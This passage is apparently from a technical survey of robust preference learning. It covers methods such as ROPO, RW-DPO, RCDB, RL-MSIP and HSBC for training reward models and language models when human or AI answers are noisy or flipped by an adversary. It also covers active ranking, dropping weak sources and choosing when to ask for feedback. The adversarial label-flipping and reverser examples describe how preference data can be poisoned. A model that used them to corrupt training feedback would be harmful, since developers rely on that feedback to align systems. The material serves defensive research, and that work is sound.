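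*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) alternates between training the language model and discarding as suspect the 20% of comparisons that the model fits worst. It also changes how much weight each answer gets in training. Under ordinary DPO, an answer's weight is 0.5 when the model scores the two responses equally and 0.98 when it scores the rejected response 4 points higher. Under ROPO, the weights are about 1 and 0.31, so training concentrates on close comparisons and gives less weight to answers that the model strongly contradicts.

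In one test with artificially flipped answers, 60% of the comparisons that ROPO discarded had been flipped, against about 34% when the researchers ranked comparisons by the ordinary DPO loss. Even so, 40% of the comparisons ROPO discarded had not been flipped.

Most of ROPO's benefit on one dataset came from changing how strongly each comparison affects training. With 40% of answers flipped, DPO's win rate against an older OpenAI model was 82.7%. Changing the weighting raised it to 86.3%, and also discarding some comparisons raised it to 88.1%. With no artificial flips, the new weighting lowered the win rate from 90.6% to 89.2%. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that discarding a fixed share of comparisons can remove too much from a clean dataset and too little from a bad one.

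### Why an honest answer can look like an error

Under Bradley–Terry, honest sources often choose the lower-scoring option when the two options are close in score. The table shows how often a source with β = 1 does this. It also shows how many of the answers that contradict the reward were flipped by an adversary, if the adversary flips one answer in ten at random. The calculations assume that the learner already knows the true reward.

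| Score gap | Honest answers that contradict the reward | Share of contradicting answers that are flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | 12% |
| 1 | 27% | 23% |
| 3 | 5% | 69% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 98% |

When two options' scores differ by 1, more than three quarters of the answers favouring the lower-scoring option are honest. Dropping all the answers for that option would remove the evidence that the two are close. Only answers favouring the higher-scoring option would remain, and the learner would estimate an enormous gap.

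A softer method avoids this mistake. With q = 0.9, the formula in *RE-PO* assigns 77% confidence to an answer that contradicts the current model on a gap of 1, so training still mostly follows that answer. But that confidence is correct only if the model's gap is correct.

A learner partway through training does not yet have the right gaps. Liang and colleagues give an example in which 30% of answers are flipped and honest answers would favor the better reply 60% of the time. In this example, the DPO loss is reliably higher on a flipped answer than on an honest one only if the model's predicted probabilities are already within 4 percentage points of their final values.

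Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a limit on how well any method can identify flipped answers when each comparison has only one answer. If each answer has a 50% chance of being flipped, even a learner that knows the true reward must misjudge a fraction 1/(1 + e^|gap|) of them, where the gap is the difference in reward between the two replies. For a gap of 1, that is 27%. To identify every flip in a dataset of 20,000 comparisons, the learner would need gaps of about 10 throughout, because an honest source still errs about once in 20,000 answers at that gap. Real pairs of chatbot replies rarely differ that much.

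### What later tests found

Luo and colleagues' own method, RW-DPO, gives each comparison a weight that works like Crowd-BT's q but applies to a single answer. An answer has no effect on training at a weight of ½ and counts as the opposite answer at 0. Most comparisons keep a weight of exactly 1, and the weight falls only when the model's prediction contradicts the answer clearly enough.

In a simulation where only clear-cut answers were flipped, a method built like R3M flagged 99% of the flipped answers but also 35% of the correct ones, so only 19% of its flags were right. RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flipped answers and 0.8% of the correct ones, and 91% of its flags were right.

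These results did not carry over to a language model. When Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 10% to 30% of the answers in a chatbot dataset, RW-DPO found fewer than a third of the flips, and at least half of its flags were wrong. Even so, an AI judge preferred the RW-DPO chatbot's replies to those of a DPO model trained on unflipped answers 54.1% of the time on average, compared with 40.7% for DPO trained on the flipped dataset.

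PLC-DPO, another method from 2026, did equally well, with 54.0%. It divides the weight it gives each comparison among three possibilities: the answer is right, it is flipped, or the replies are tied. Its developers had found that it beat ROPO at every flip rate they tried. But by the end of Luo and colleagues' test, PLC-DPO was no more likely to correct a flipped answer than an unflipped one, so finding the wrong answers can't be the main reason for its success.

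Random flips are also easier to handle than systematic ones. In another of Luo and colleagues' simulations, the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. The angle between the learned and true preferences was 0.59 for plain DPO and 0.57 to 0.59 for all the robust methods, compared with 0.15 for a learner given the correct answers. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports a similar problem with flips that depend on the length of the replies. When these flips affected 20% or more of the answers, Dr. DPO, which was designed to resist noise, did worse than plain DPO.

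### Giving unfamiliar comparisons less weight

A learner can limit the harm of bad answers without identifying their source by deciding how much each answer will count before seeing it. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) does this for a simple model of learning over time. In each of T rounds, the learner receives a context, such as a user's request, and picks two options, such as two replies. A source then says which is better. An adversary sees the pair and the honest answer and may flip that answer, but at most C times in total, where C is called the corruption budget.

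Di and colleagues assume that an option's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, so the learner has to find d coefficients. Let x be the difference between the two options' features. The learner keeps a matrix V, which records how much evidence it has about each combination of features:

V = λI + κ × (sum of w x xᵀ over past comparisons)

Here λ is a small constant, I is the identity matrix, w is the weight of a past answer, and κ is the smallest slope of the function σ over the possible score gaps. The learner's uncertainty about a new comparison is

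u = √(xᵀ V⁻¹ x)

and the weight of its answer is

w = min(1, a/u)

where a is a threshold that the designer sets.

Suppose replies have two features, length and accuracy. The learner has compared many replies of different lengths but few that differ in accuracy, so V has an entry of 100 for length, 4 for accuracy and 0 elsewhere. A pair that differs by one unit of length has an uncertainty of 0.1, and a pair that differs by one unit of accuracy has an uncertainty of 0.5. If a = 0.1, the first pair has a weight of 1 and the second has a weight of 0.2.

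Without the weights, one flipped answer could move the length coefficient by about 1/100 and the accuracy coefficient by about 1/4. The weight of 0.2 reduces the change in the accuracy coefficient to about 1/20, but it also makes five honest answers about accuracy count as one. The uncertainty falls as evidence accumulates, and by the time the entry for accuracy reaches 100, new answers about it count in full.

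Each round of the algorithm, called RCDB, has three steps:

1. Fit the coefficients to all past answers with a weighted version of Bradley–Terry.
2. Pick the pair of options with the highest total estimated reward plus a bonus proportional to u.
3. Observe the answer, give it the weight above, and update V.

The bonus in the second step leads the learner to try comparisons it has little data on, but the weight in the third step limits how much the answers affect its estimates.

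Because the weight depends on the pair and not on the answer, an unexpected honest answer counts as much as an expected answer to the same question. The learner therefore does not reinforce its own mistakes by discounting answers that contradict its predictions.

### What each flipped answer costs

Because w × u never exceeds a, the C flipped answers can add at most aC to the learner's error, measured relative to the evidence in V. Di and colleagues set a in proportion to 1/C, so aC is the same for every budget. A larger budget therefore leads to smaller weights and slower learning, without raising this limit.

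Regret adds up how much worse the chosen options were than the best one over all the rounds. With high probability, RCDB's regret is at most of the order of

(d√T + dC) / κ

ignoring logarithms. Di and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this in general. With T = 10,000 and C = 50, and leaving out the common factor d/κ, the honest part of the regret is 100 and the flips add 50. Each flip costs a fixed amount however long the learning continues. Up to about 100 flips, the adversary does no more damage than the ordinary cost of learning from noisy answers.

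The factor 1/κ can be very large. For the usual σ, it is at least 2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B), where B limits the size of the coefficients, which is about 9.5 when B = 1 and 405 when B = 3. A second version of the algorithm removes 1/κ from the √T term by estimating the slope of σ for each comparison instead of using the worst-case value. The factor remains in the term for flips because the adversary can save flips for clear-cut comparisons, where an honest answer reveals little about the exact gap but a flipped one is strong evidence for something false.

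Di and colleagues tested RCDB on synthetic data, where it did better than earlier algorithms when an adversary flipped answers. They assume the features are known, which is harder to meet with a language model because its reward model learns its own features during training.

### Protecting the worst outcomes

Regret usually measures average performance, but an operator may care most about rare failures. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) adapts the same weights to conditional value-at-risk, the average return in the worst fraction p of episodes. A source compares the learner's behavior in each episode with a fixed reference, and an adversary can flip at most C of the answers.

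False answers do more harm under this measure. If p = 0.05, an episode in the worst 5% counts 20 times as much as it would in an ordinary average, and so does an error in its estimated reward. For K episodes, the main terms of Ni and Lai's regret bound are

(d/κ)√(K/p) + dC/(κp)

With p = 0.05, the loss from learning from honest answers rises by a factor of about 4.5, and the loss from flipped answers rises by a factor of 20. The loss from honest errors grows less because they are spread over many episodes, and putting more weight on the worst episodes puts less on the others, but an adversary can aim its flips at the worst episodes.

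Ni and Lai simulated a small problem with two reward features, 6,000 episodes and 20 flips, and measured performance in the worst fifth of outcomes. Under four kinds of attack, the algorithm's average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700 with uncertainty weights and about twice that, between 5,367 and 5,505, without them. When the learner also had to discover how its actions affected what happened next, average regret was about 3,600 with the weights and 6,000 without them.

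### Many sources with limited errors

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, consider M sources that all answer the same questions. In each of K rounds, the learner tries its current policy and a fixed reference policy, and every source says which result is better. An ideal source would prefer the learner's result with some probability p*, while source m prefers it with probability p_m. Each source has a corruption budget ω, which limits its total departure from the ideal:

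sum of |p_m − p*| over all K rounds ≤ ω

With a budget of ω = 10, a source that says yes 79% of the time when the ideal source would do so 80% of the time uses up 0.01 per round and could do this for 1,000 rounds. A source that turns a probability of 95% into 5% uses up 0.9 per round and could do so for only 11 rounds.

Shi and colleagues' algorithm, RL-MSIP, fits a reward function to all the answers but gives less weight to rounds about which plausible reward functions still disagree widely. It then picks the policy with the highest sum of estimated value and uncertainty bonus. To keep the calculations stable, it uses a weighted sample of past rounds, chosen to retain those that most affect the estimates.

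Regret here is the total shortfall, compared with the best policy, in the probability that an ideal source would prefer the learner's result to the reference. When the learner knows how its actions affect the environment, RL-MSIP's regret is of the order of

√(K/M) + ω

The first term comes from random error, and averaging over M independent answers reduces it. The second comes from corruption, and extra sources do not reduce it in the worst case. The table gives the result for K = 10,000 and ω = 10, ignoring constants, logarithms and the complexity of the reward.

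| Sources M | √(K/M) | Regret with ω = 10 | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 50 | 60 | 40,000 |
| 16 | 25 | 35 | 160,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 1,000,000 |

A learner that pools all the answers with equal weight and allows only for random error can have regret of the order of ω√K, which is 1,000 for the same K and ω. With four sources, this is an average loss of 10 percentage points per round, compared with 0.6 for RL-MSIP.

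When a learner pools answers from all sources, a few misleading answers about unfamiliar options can shift its estimate so far that it rules out the true reward and confidently keeps choosing an inferior policy. This is a worst case, and ordinary errors may do much less damage.

### Why some loss is unavoidable

Shi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret of a lower order than the larger of √(K/M) and ω. This lower bound matches their upper bound, since the sum of two positive numbers is at most twice the larger.

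The argument for ω uses an example with two policies. An ideal source would prefer one of them to the reference 50.1% of the time and the other 50% of the time, but every actual source answers at random. Each source departs from the ideal by 0.001 whenever the learner uses the better policy, so its total departure over 10,000 rounds stays within a budget of 10. The answers don't show which policy is better. If each is equally likely to be the better one, the learner uses the worse policy half the time on average and loses 0.001 in each of about 5,000 rounds, a total of 5.

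The bounds match only when the learner already knows how its actions affect the environment. Having to learn this adds a term of order √K, multiplied by factors for the length of an episode and the complexity of the environment. The term doesn't shrink with more sources, because four people watching the same robot movement still provide only one observation of how the robot moves. With K = 10,000 and those factors left out, the term adds about 100 to the 60 in the example. It applies to most robots, but not to a chatbot that gives a single reply.

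### Sources that keep making errors

A fixed budget suits sources that go wrong only occasionally. A source that errs at a constant rate uses up the same amount of its budget every round, so the budget must grow in proportion to K. If the ideal source has β = 1 and every question has a gap of 1, a coin-flipper departs from the ideal by 0.23 per round and exceeds a budget of 10 within 44 rounds. A source with β = −1 exceeds it within 22 rounds.

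Even a source with β = 2, which is right more often than the ideal source, exceeds the budget within 67 rounds. This happens because the budget counts any departure from the ideal probabilities, whether or not it misleads the learner.

Over 10,000 rounds, the coin-flipper needs a budget of about 2,300, so the bound allows an average loss of 0.23 per round. This figure does not shrink with more rounds, and the formula omits constants that could raise it above the maximum possible loss. Shi and colleagues show that if the budget ω grows in proportion to the number of rounds K, no algorithm can guarantee that the average loss will fall towards zero.

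The learner may still do well in such cases, because the average answer usually points in the right direction when most sources are reliable. But RL-MSIP effectively uses only that average, so it cannot identify a reverser and invert its answers, as a learner with signed trust could.

The same problem affects RCDB. If an adversary flips 1% of the answers, 10,000 rounds contain 100 flips, which equals √T. A million rounds contain 10,000 flips, which is ten times √T, and the loss from flips dominates.

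RL-MSIP also does not reduce human work, because every source answers in every round. In the example, using four sources instead of one lowers the regret from 110 to 60 but requires four times as many answers.

### Setting the budget in advance

The designer of a robust learner usually has to supply some limit before learning begins, without knowing how many answers will be wrong.

| Method | What the designer must supply | What can go wrong |
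|---|---|---|
| R3M | A penalty, but no budget | The guarantee weakens if a fixed share of answers is wrong |
| ROPO | The share of comparisons to discard | It discards good answers or keeps bad ones |
| RW-DPO | Two settings for the penalty, but no budget | The first fit may point in the wrong direction |
| RCDB | An upper limit on flips | If there are more flips, regret can grow in proportion to T |
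| Ni and Lai's method | An upper limit on flips | If there are more flips, the guarantee no longer holds |
| RL-MSIP | An upper limit on ω | If any source exceeds it, regret can grow in proportion to K |

R3M and RW-DPO need no budget but rely on other assumptions. The guarantee for RW-DPO allows a fixed share of flips as long as the first fit with ordinary DPO points in roughly the right direction. Even a minority of flips can prevent this if they depend on the content of the replies. The guarantee also does not cover the settings Luo and colleagues used for their language model.

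RCDB's regret bound depends on the designer's chosen limit on flips, not on how many occur. With T = 10,000 and the factor d/κ left out, a limit of 100 gives a bound of 200 and a limit of 1,000 gives 1,100, even with no flips. If the limit is too low, the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

A limit of about √T is a natural compromise, because the bound then has the same order as it would without an adversary. Di and colleagues cite a proof that an algorithm with nearly optimal regret on honest answers cannot also guarantee that its average loss will shrink if the adversary sees the learner's choices and the number of flips grows faster than √T. An earlier algorithm by Agarwal and colleagues (2021) needs no limit, but it assumes that the adversary acts before the learner picks a pair.

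Shi and colleagues suggest a similar default, √(K/M), for RL-MSIP. In the example with four sources, the default is 50, which raises the bound from 60 to 100 but protects against a budget five times as large.

Protecting against corrupted answers can increase regret when attacks are weak. Ni and Lai found that an algorithm that ignored corruption sometimes had lower regret than their robust one because it explored less. But the range of plausible rewards reported by the algorithm that ignored corruption became unreliable as flips increased. With 60 flips in 6,000 episodes, the range failed to contain the true reward throughout the run in two of ten trials, and with 80 flips it failed in all ten.

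A project could use trusted answers to estimate how many of its past answers were wrong. That would help it choose a limit for careless sources, whose error rate is fairly stable, but an adversary that has answered correctly so far may still have all its wrong answers left to give.

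## Asking fewer questions by choosing comparisons and dropping weak sources

A learner that chooses its own comparisons can often reach the same ranking with far fewer answers than one that takes whatever comparisons arrive. It can reduce the number further by identifying weak sources and no longer asking them.

### Sorting with few comparisons

Suppose a learner has ranked 1,000 chatbot replies and has to add one more. Comparing the new reply with every reply on the list would take 1,000 questions, but binary search takes about ten. The learner compares the new reply with the one in the middle of the list, then with the middle one of the remaining half, and so on. Each answer halves the number of possible positions, so adding to a list of N items takes about log₂ N questions.

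Ranking all N replies this way takes about N log₂ N comparisons, or roughly 10,000 for 1,000 replies. According to *Just Sort It!* (2015), the number grows as N² if the learner compares random pairs, and 1,000 replies form 499,500 pairs. Random pairs are inefficient because neighbours in the ranking are hard to put in order without comparing them directly, and with 1,000 replies only one pair in 500 consists of neighbours.

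### Why the learner has to repeat questions

One wrong answer can make a binary search misplace a reply. If the first answer is wrong, the search continues in the wrong half of the list, and later answers only determine where in that half the reply goes. A source that is right 90% of the time gets ten answers in a row right only 35% of the time.

The learner therefore repeats each question until the answer is statistically clear. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) describes a simple rule in which the learner updates the odds after each reply, as in the weighted vote, and stops when the chance of error falls below a target. For a target of one error in 1,000, the learner has to ask an average of about five times if the source is right 90% of the time, and about 350 times if it is right 55% of the time.

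Applying a strict target at every step multiplies the number of comparisons needed for sorting by roughly another factor of log N. The best methods avoid this by searching loosely at first. They put each item into a short stretch of the list with a modest chance of error, sort each stretch carefully, and then repair the few misplaced items. Gu and Xu prove that when each comparison has a 10% chance of being wrong, the best possible method needs about 2.28 N log₂ N comparisons to sort a long list. When the chance is 45%, their formula gives about 173 N log₂ N.

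These figures assume that errors are independent each time a comparison is repeated. But a person who sees the same pair again may remember their first answer or make the same mistake for the same reason. If the learner can compare each pair only once, no method can reliably recover the full order. A project can ask different people instead, but it would need 350 people to get 350 independent answers to one question.

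*Just Sort It!* offers a less demanding alternative for projects that can accept an approximate ranking. The learner sorts the items several times without trying to correct the errors. In the paper's tests, all the adaptive strategies improved the ranking noticeably faster than random sampling did.

### Ranking and dropping sources at the same time

Wu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Sampling for Heterogeneous Rank Aggregation from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, combine noisy binary search with the removal of weak sources. They assume that each source is right with probability ½ + a. The margin a differs between sources but is the same for every pair of items, however close. All M sources start in an active group, and the algorithm repeats four steps for each new item:

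1. Search for the item's place in the list, putting each question to random members of the active group until the answer is clear.
2. Insert the item and treat its position as the truth.
3. Score every source by the share of its answers so far that agree with the settled positions.
4. Drop any source whose score is clearly below that of the best.

In the first step, the learner stops after r answers if the share favouring one item differs from ½ by at least

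√( ln(π²r² / 3δ) / 2r )

where δ is the chance of error it will accept for that comparison. With δ = 1/16, about 20 unanimous answers are enough, as are 76 out of 100 or 595 out of 1,000. Such a loose target is safe because the search can also move back up. At each stage it checks whether the item really belongs in the current part of the list, and returns to a larger part if it does not.

The group's average margin is unknown, so the learner starts with an assumed minimum of ¼ and allows about 28 answers per comparison. If it can't place the item, it halves that minimum and allows four times as many answers.

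The scoring step needs no extra questions. If a new reply ends up in 40th place, a source that preferred it to the reply now in 60th place was right, and one that preferred it to the reply in 20th was wrong.

For the fourth step, the analysis puts a margin of error around each score:

e = √( ln(2MN/δ) / 2s )

Here δ is the chance that the whole ranking fails, and s is the smallest number of answers from any active source. The algorithm drops a source if its score plus e is below another source's score minus e. It does not start dropping sources until it has 2M² ln(NM/δ) answers in total.

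With ten sources, 100 items and δ = 5%, that threshold is about 2,000 answers, or 200 per source. About 170 answers per source are enough to distinguish a margin of 0.4 from one of 0.05. Distinguishing 0.4 from 0.35 takes about 8,500 per source, but keeping a source nearly as good as the best does little harm.

### What a weak source costs

Ranking from a single source takes a number of answers proportional to N/a², ignoring logarithmic factors. *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking* (2019) gives the single-source algorithm that Wu and colleagues extend, and proves that no method can beat it by more than a constant factor when every pair has the same margin. If the learner asks random members of a group and weights their answers equally, the group behaves like one source with the average margin.

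Suppose one source is right 90% of the time, a margin of 0.4, and nine others are right 55% of the time, a margin of 0.05. The average margin is 0.085, so asking sources at random takes (0.4 / 0.085)², or about 22 times as many questions as asking only the best source.

| Weak sources still in the group | Average margin | Cost compared with asking only the best |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.085 | 22 times |
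| 4 | 0.12 | 11 times |
| 1 | 0.225 | 3.2 times |
| 0 | 0.4 | the same |

Dropping five of the nine weak sources halves the number of questions needed. Keeping even one weak source, however, takes more than three times as many questions as dropping all nine, because that source gives half the answers.

Part of the factor of 22 comes from counting all answers equally. If the learner knew the margins and used log-odds weights, asking sources at random would take about nine times as many questions as asking the best source, because nine in ten questions would still go to sources that are barely better than a coin flip.

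### The full complexity theorem

Wu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, their algorithm returns the exact ranking. To state the cost, let

F(x) = (ln ln(1/x) + ln(N/δ)) / x²

This is the cost per item, up to a constant, of asking a source with margin x. Let a* be the best source's margin, ā the average margin at the start, S_z the number of answers the learner has before it inserts item z, and T the threshold 2M² ln(NM/δ). The number of answers is at most of the order of

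N F(a*) + Σ_early [F(ā) − F(a*)] + L √ln(2MN/δ) Σ_late √(M/S_z)

The first sum covers items with S_z below T, and the second covers the rest. The factor L is

L = [F(a*³/25) − F(a*)] / (a* − a*³/25)

The first term is the number of questions needed when asking only the best source. The second is the number of extra questions for items that the learner inserts before it can drop any source. The third is the number of extra questions due to weak sources that remain for a while afterwards, and it adds less per item as the scores become more accurate. If M is much smaller than √N, the second and third terms grow more slowly than N, so on a long enough list the algorithm asks about as many questions as it would if it used only the best source from the start.

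The list may have to be extremely long. In the example with ten sources, 100 items and δ = 5%, L is about 3.6 million, while F(a*) is only 47. The formula for L allows for an active group whose average margin is far lower than in this example. Replacing that worst case with the actual starting average of 0.085 reduces L to about 3,600, but the third term still dominates at ordinary list lengths. The theorem is therefore of little use for estimating how many answers a project with a few hundred items would need.

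The method is also better suited to small groups of sources. With 100 sources and 100 items, the learner needs about 244,000 answers before it can drop any of them. With 227 annotators and 10,000 items, the size of MultiPref, it would need about 1.8 million answers, whereas MultiPref contains about 40,000 judgments.

Wu and colleagues suggest testing only a random subset of a large crowd. If one source in ten is close to the best, 44 random picks include at least one of them with 99% probability, whatever the size of the crowd. They describe this for a simpler method with two stages. The first stage asks random sources to decide the order of a single pair. The second tests each source repeatedly on that pair, then uses the one that does best to rank all the items.

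### Simulated tests of dropping sources

In the main experiments, nine simulated sources ranked between 10 and 100 items. In two of the three settings, three sources were more accurate than the rest. Wu and colleagues ran each setting 100 times and compared their algorithm with random asking, the two-stage method, and an ideal learner that knew the best source from the start.

In most cases the new algorithm needed almost as few answers as the ideal learner. The two-stage method used a fixed number of questions to find a good source. This was worthwhile when the accurate sources were much better than the others, but not when the difference was small. In the third setting, where all nine sources were equally accurate, those questions were wasted. In further tests with 18 and 36 sources, the new algorithm's advantage over asking at random shrank because each source gave fewer answers and the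 weak ones took longer to find.

It is unclear how many questions could be saved by asking only the best sources. Wu and colleagues describe the weak sources as right about 55% of the time, but their formula gives 82%. If the best sources are right 99.9% of the time, as the same formula implies in the most favourable setting, asking sources at random should take only about 1.7 times as many questions as asking the best. With accuracies of 55% and 99%, it would take about six times as many.

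Every method recovered the exact ranking in every run. Wu and colleagues explain that the algorithms ask more questions than necessary because their error limits are cautious. Even with 10 items and 9 sources, the learner passed the threshold for dropping sources by the end of its first insertion, so this one insertion took more than 700 answers. A project that doesn't need an exact ranking would probably do better with looser limits.

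Real sources also find some pairs harder than others. Under Bradley–Terry with β = 1, the margin is 0.23 for a gap of 1 and 0.025 for a gap of 0.1, so the closer pair takes about 85 times as many answers to settle. *Active Ranking without Strong Stochastic Transitivity* (Lou, Jin and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm for exact ranking. The number of answers it needs depends only on how clearly sources distinguish neighbours in the true order. It does not require sources to find distant pairs easier than close ones.

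### What reversed sources do to the scores

Wu and colleagues assume that every source is right more than half the time. Their algorithm can still work under some violations of this assumption, because the group's average margin determines where each item goes.

Suppose that seven sources are right 80% of the time and three reverse their answers, so they are right 20% of the time. The average margin over chance is 0.12. The items still end up in the right order, but this takes about six times as many questions as asking only the honest sources. The scoring step scores the honest sources at about 80% and the reversers at about 20%, and the algorithm drops the reversers as soon as it can instead of inverting their answers.

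With three honest sources and seven reversers, the average margin is −0.12. The learner places each new item at the mirror image of its true position and treats that position as correct. The honest sources now score 20% against this reversed ranking, so the algorithm drops them. The seven reversers agree with it 80% of the time, so later insertions need fewer answers and the scores look better than before.

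As with signed trust, one consistent reverser can outweigh several weak honest sources. Even if it doesn't, it increases the number of questions needed. For example, nine honest sources with a margin of 0.05 each and one reverser at −0.4 have an average margin of only 0.005. Until the algorithm drops the reverser, each insertion takes 100 times as many questions as it would with the nine alone. An adversary can therefore use up a project's budget without changing the ranking.

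Scoring every source on a few trusted answers before the first insertion would reduce this risk.

### Choosing questions by disagreement

A robot's reward model has to score movements that nobody has seen yet, so the learner can't search a fixed list of movements. It can search the possible rewards instead. If every answer ruled out half of them, ten answers would reduce 1,000 candidates to one.

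Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, apply this idea to neural networks. Their method, HSBC, keeps a sample of 16 reward networks that fit the answers so far. It asks only about pairs of clips on which these networks disagree, because a pair on which all of them agree would probably rule none of them out. If n₊ networks prefer the first clip and n₋ prefer the second, the disagreement score is

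4 n₊ n₋ / 16²

The score is 1 when the networks split evenly and 0 when they all agree. HSBC normally requires a score above 0.75, so at least five of the 16 networks must disagree with the others. After a batch of ten answers, it removes the rewards that do not fit them and draws a new sample from the rest.

If all answers are true, Xie and colleagues prove that the number needed to predict preferences with error rate ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, is at most of the order of

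ζ (d ln ζ + ln(ln(1/ε)/δ)) ln(1/ε)

Here d measures how flexible the reward model is, and ζ measures the number of pairs that nearly correct rewards still rank differently. Reducing the error rate from 10% to 1% roughly doubles this bound, whereas a learner that asks random questions needs about ten times as many answers for the same improvement. But the experiments used a neural network with more than 130,000 weights, for which d is very large, so the bound does not explain why about 1,000 answers were enough.

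### The cautious cut

Under the basic rule, a single false answer removes the true reward from the set of candidates, and no later answer can restore it because the set only shrinks.

HSBC therefore lets each candidate reward disagree with some of the answers. The designer chooses a caution level γ, the largest share of answers in a batch that might be false. In a batch of ten with γ = 20%, a candidate is kept if it agrees with at least eight answers. If at most two answers in each batch are false, the true reward is always kept, even if an adversary chose which two to falsify. The learner doesn't have to identify the false answers, but each batch removes fewer wrong candidates.

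The limit applies to each batch separately, which is harder to satisfy than a limit on the average. If each answer has an independent 20% chance of being false, about a third of batches of ten will contain more than two false answers. Over 100 batches, the guarantee would almost certainly fail at γ = 20%. Larger batches would help, since the share of false answers varies less in a batch of 100.

Xie and colleagues tested HSBC on simulated robots. A program gave the answers and flipped a random selection of them in each batch. They compared HSBC with ordinary Bradley–Terry training based on PEBBLE. The table gives performance as a share of what the robot achieves with the true reward, averaged over five runs.

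| Task | False answers | Bradley–Terry | HSBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 0% | 96% | 93% |
| Balancing a pole | 30% | 29% | 75% |
| Walking | 0% | 94% | 97% |
| Walking | 30% | 59% | 88% |
| Humanoid standing up | 0% | 51% | 64% |
| Humanoid standing up | 30% | 33% | 51% |

The Bradley–Terry learner also chose its questions by disagreement, so the results at 30% mainly show the value of the cautious cut. In a separate walking-robot test with only true answers, asking about disputed pairs sped up learning.

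The main tests set γ to the actual share of false answers, which a real designer would not know. When 20% of the answers about the walking robot were false, setting γ to 30% made little difference, but setting it to zero greatly reduced performance. Overestimating the error rate therefore seems safer than ignoring it, although Xie and colleagues expect a higher γ to require more questions. False answers also increased the number of questions used, with the published settings allowing 800 answers for the walking robot when all are true and 1,200 when 20% are false.

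HSBC pools all the answers and doesn't estimate each source's reliability. If most answers in every batch are reversed, HSBC removes the true reward and keeps its opposite, as Wu and colleagues' algorithm does.

### Mixed results with people and language models

Randomly flipping answers does not reproduce a problem that adaptive querying creates. The pairs a learner is most uncertain about are often nearly tied, and people make the most errors when the options are close. A learner that seeks out these pairs may therefore receive a larger share of wrong answers than one that chooses pairs at random.

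Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found signs of a related problem in chatbot training. For each prompt, they generated replies with 30 language models, chose two to compare, and had an AI judge pick the better one. Training on random pairs raised the chatbot's average score on four benchmarks by 0.046, on a scale from 0 to 1. Three established methods, which select the best replies or the most uncertain pairs, raised it by 0.016 to 0.023. Two new methods, which select pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, raised it by 0.120 and 0.127. With the new methods, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced better chatbots than 60,000 random ones.

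Much of that gain may come from the contrast between the replies rather than from the judge's answers. Pairing a large model's reply with a small model's, and assuming the large model's was better, raised the score by 0.137 without a judge. But a reward model trained on the same data improved its benchmark score by only 0.100, compared with 0.278 for random pairs. The new selection methods also saved fewer comparisons for reward models, which needed about 40,000 to match training on the full dataset.

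In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues found no consistent benefit from choosing comparisons. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO. Selecting uncertain prompts, and then the pairs of replies with the largest estimated gap, did not reliably improve on random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. There may have been few large gaps to find, because all the replies to a prompt came from the model being trained. Selection did help one small model avoid occasional collapses in its general abilities.

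Both projects used AI judges, and evidence from human crowds is scarce. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) notes that earlier methods for choosing among several imperfect annotators simulated them with machine-learning models. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) applied a reward-learning method developed for a single annotator to crowd-sourced answers. The paper suggests that such answers may mix several preferences, which its method could not represent.

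*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) combines the two ways of asking fewer questions. Its learner requests feedback only on the actions it is most uncertain about, and it estimates how reliable each trainer is, including adversarial ones. It learned faster in most tests, which included simple games and a simulation of blood-glucose control, but the trainers were simulated and the results are preliminary. The learner also receives a reward directly from its environment, so it has some evidence about the right action that does not depend on the trainers.

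## Deciding which source to ask, and when

Dropping weak sources permanently makes sense when every answer costs the same. In most projects, though, a specialist costs more than a crowd worker, and every question takes time the system could spend on its task. The learner then has to decide whether to ask a cheap but noisy source, an expensive but accurate one, or neither.

### What an answer is worth

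The value of information is how much better a learner can expect its decision to be if it gets an answer before deciding. An answer has value only if it could change what the learner does.

Suppose a learner must choose between two versions of a chatbot. It assigns a 70% probability to version A being better, and choosing the worse version would lose 10 points. Without asking a source, it would pick A and expect to lose 3 points. Asking a source that is right 60% of the time deducts 0.05 points, and asking one that is right 90% of the time deducts 1 point. The table shows what the learner gains by asking either source first.

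| Plan | Expected loss | Value of information | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nobody | 3.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One answer from the 60% source | 3.00 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Nine answers from 60% sources | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| One answer from the 90% source | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A single cheap answer is worthless here, because even if it favoured B, A would still be the better bet, at 61%. Nine independent cheap answers can change the decision if at least six favour B. The accurate source is the best option at its current price, but if it cost more than 1.70 points, the nine cheap answers would be better. If the choice between A and B mattered a tenth as much, no plan in the table would be worth its cost, and the learner should ask nobody.

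*QUIVER* (2026) chooses between kinds of question that differ in cost by dividing the value of the information from each by its cost and comparing the results. The paper suggests that chatbot developers could use the same rule to decide when richer, more expensive feedback is worth buying, perhaps late in training, when the remaining choices are between good replies.

### The one-step rule

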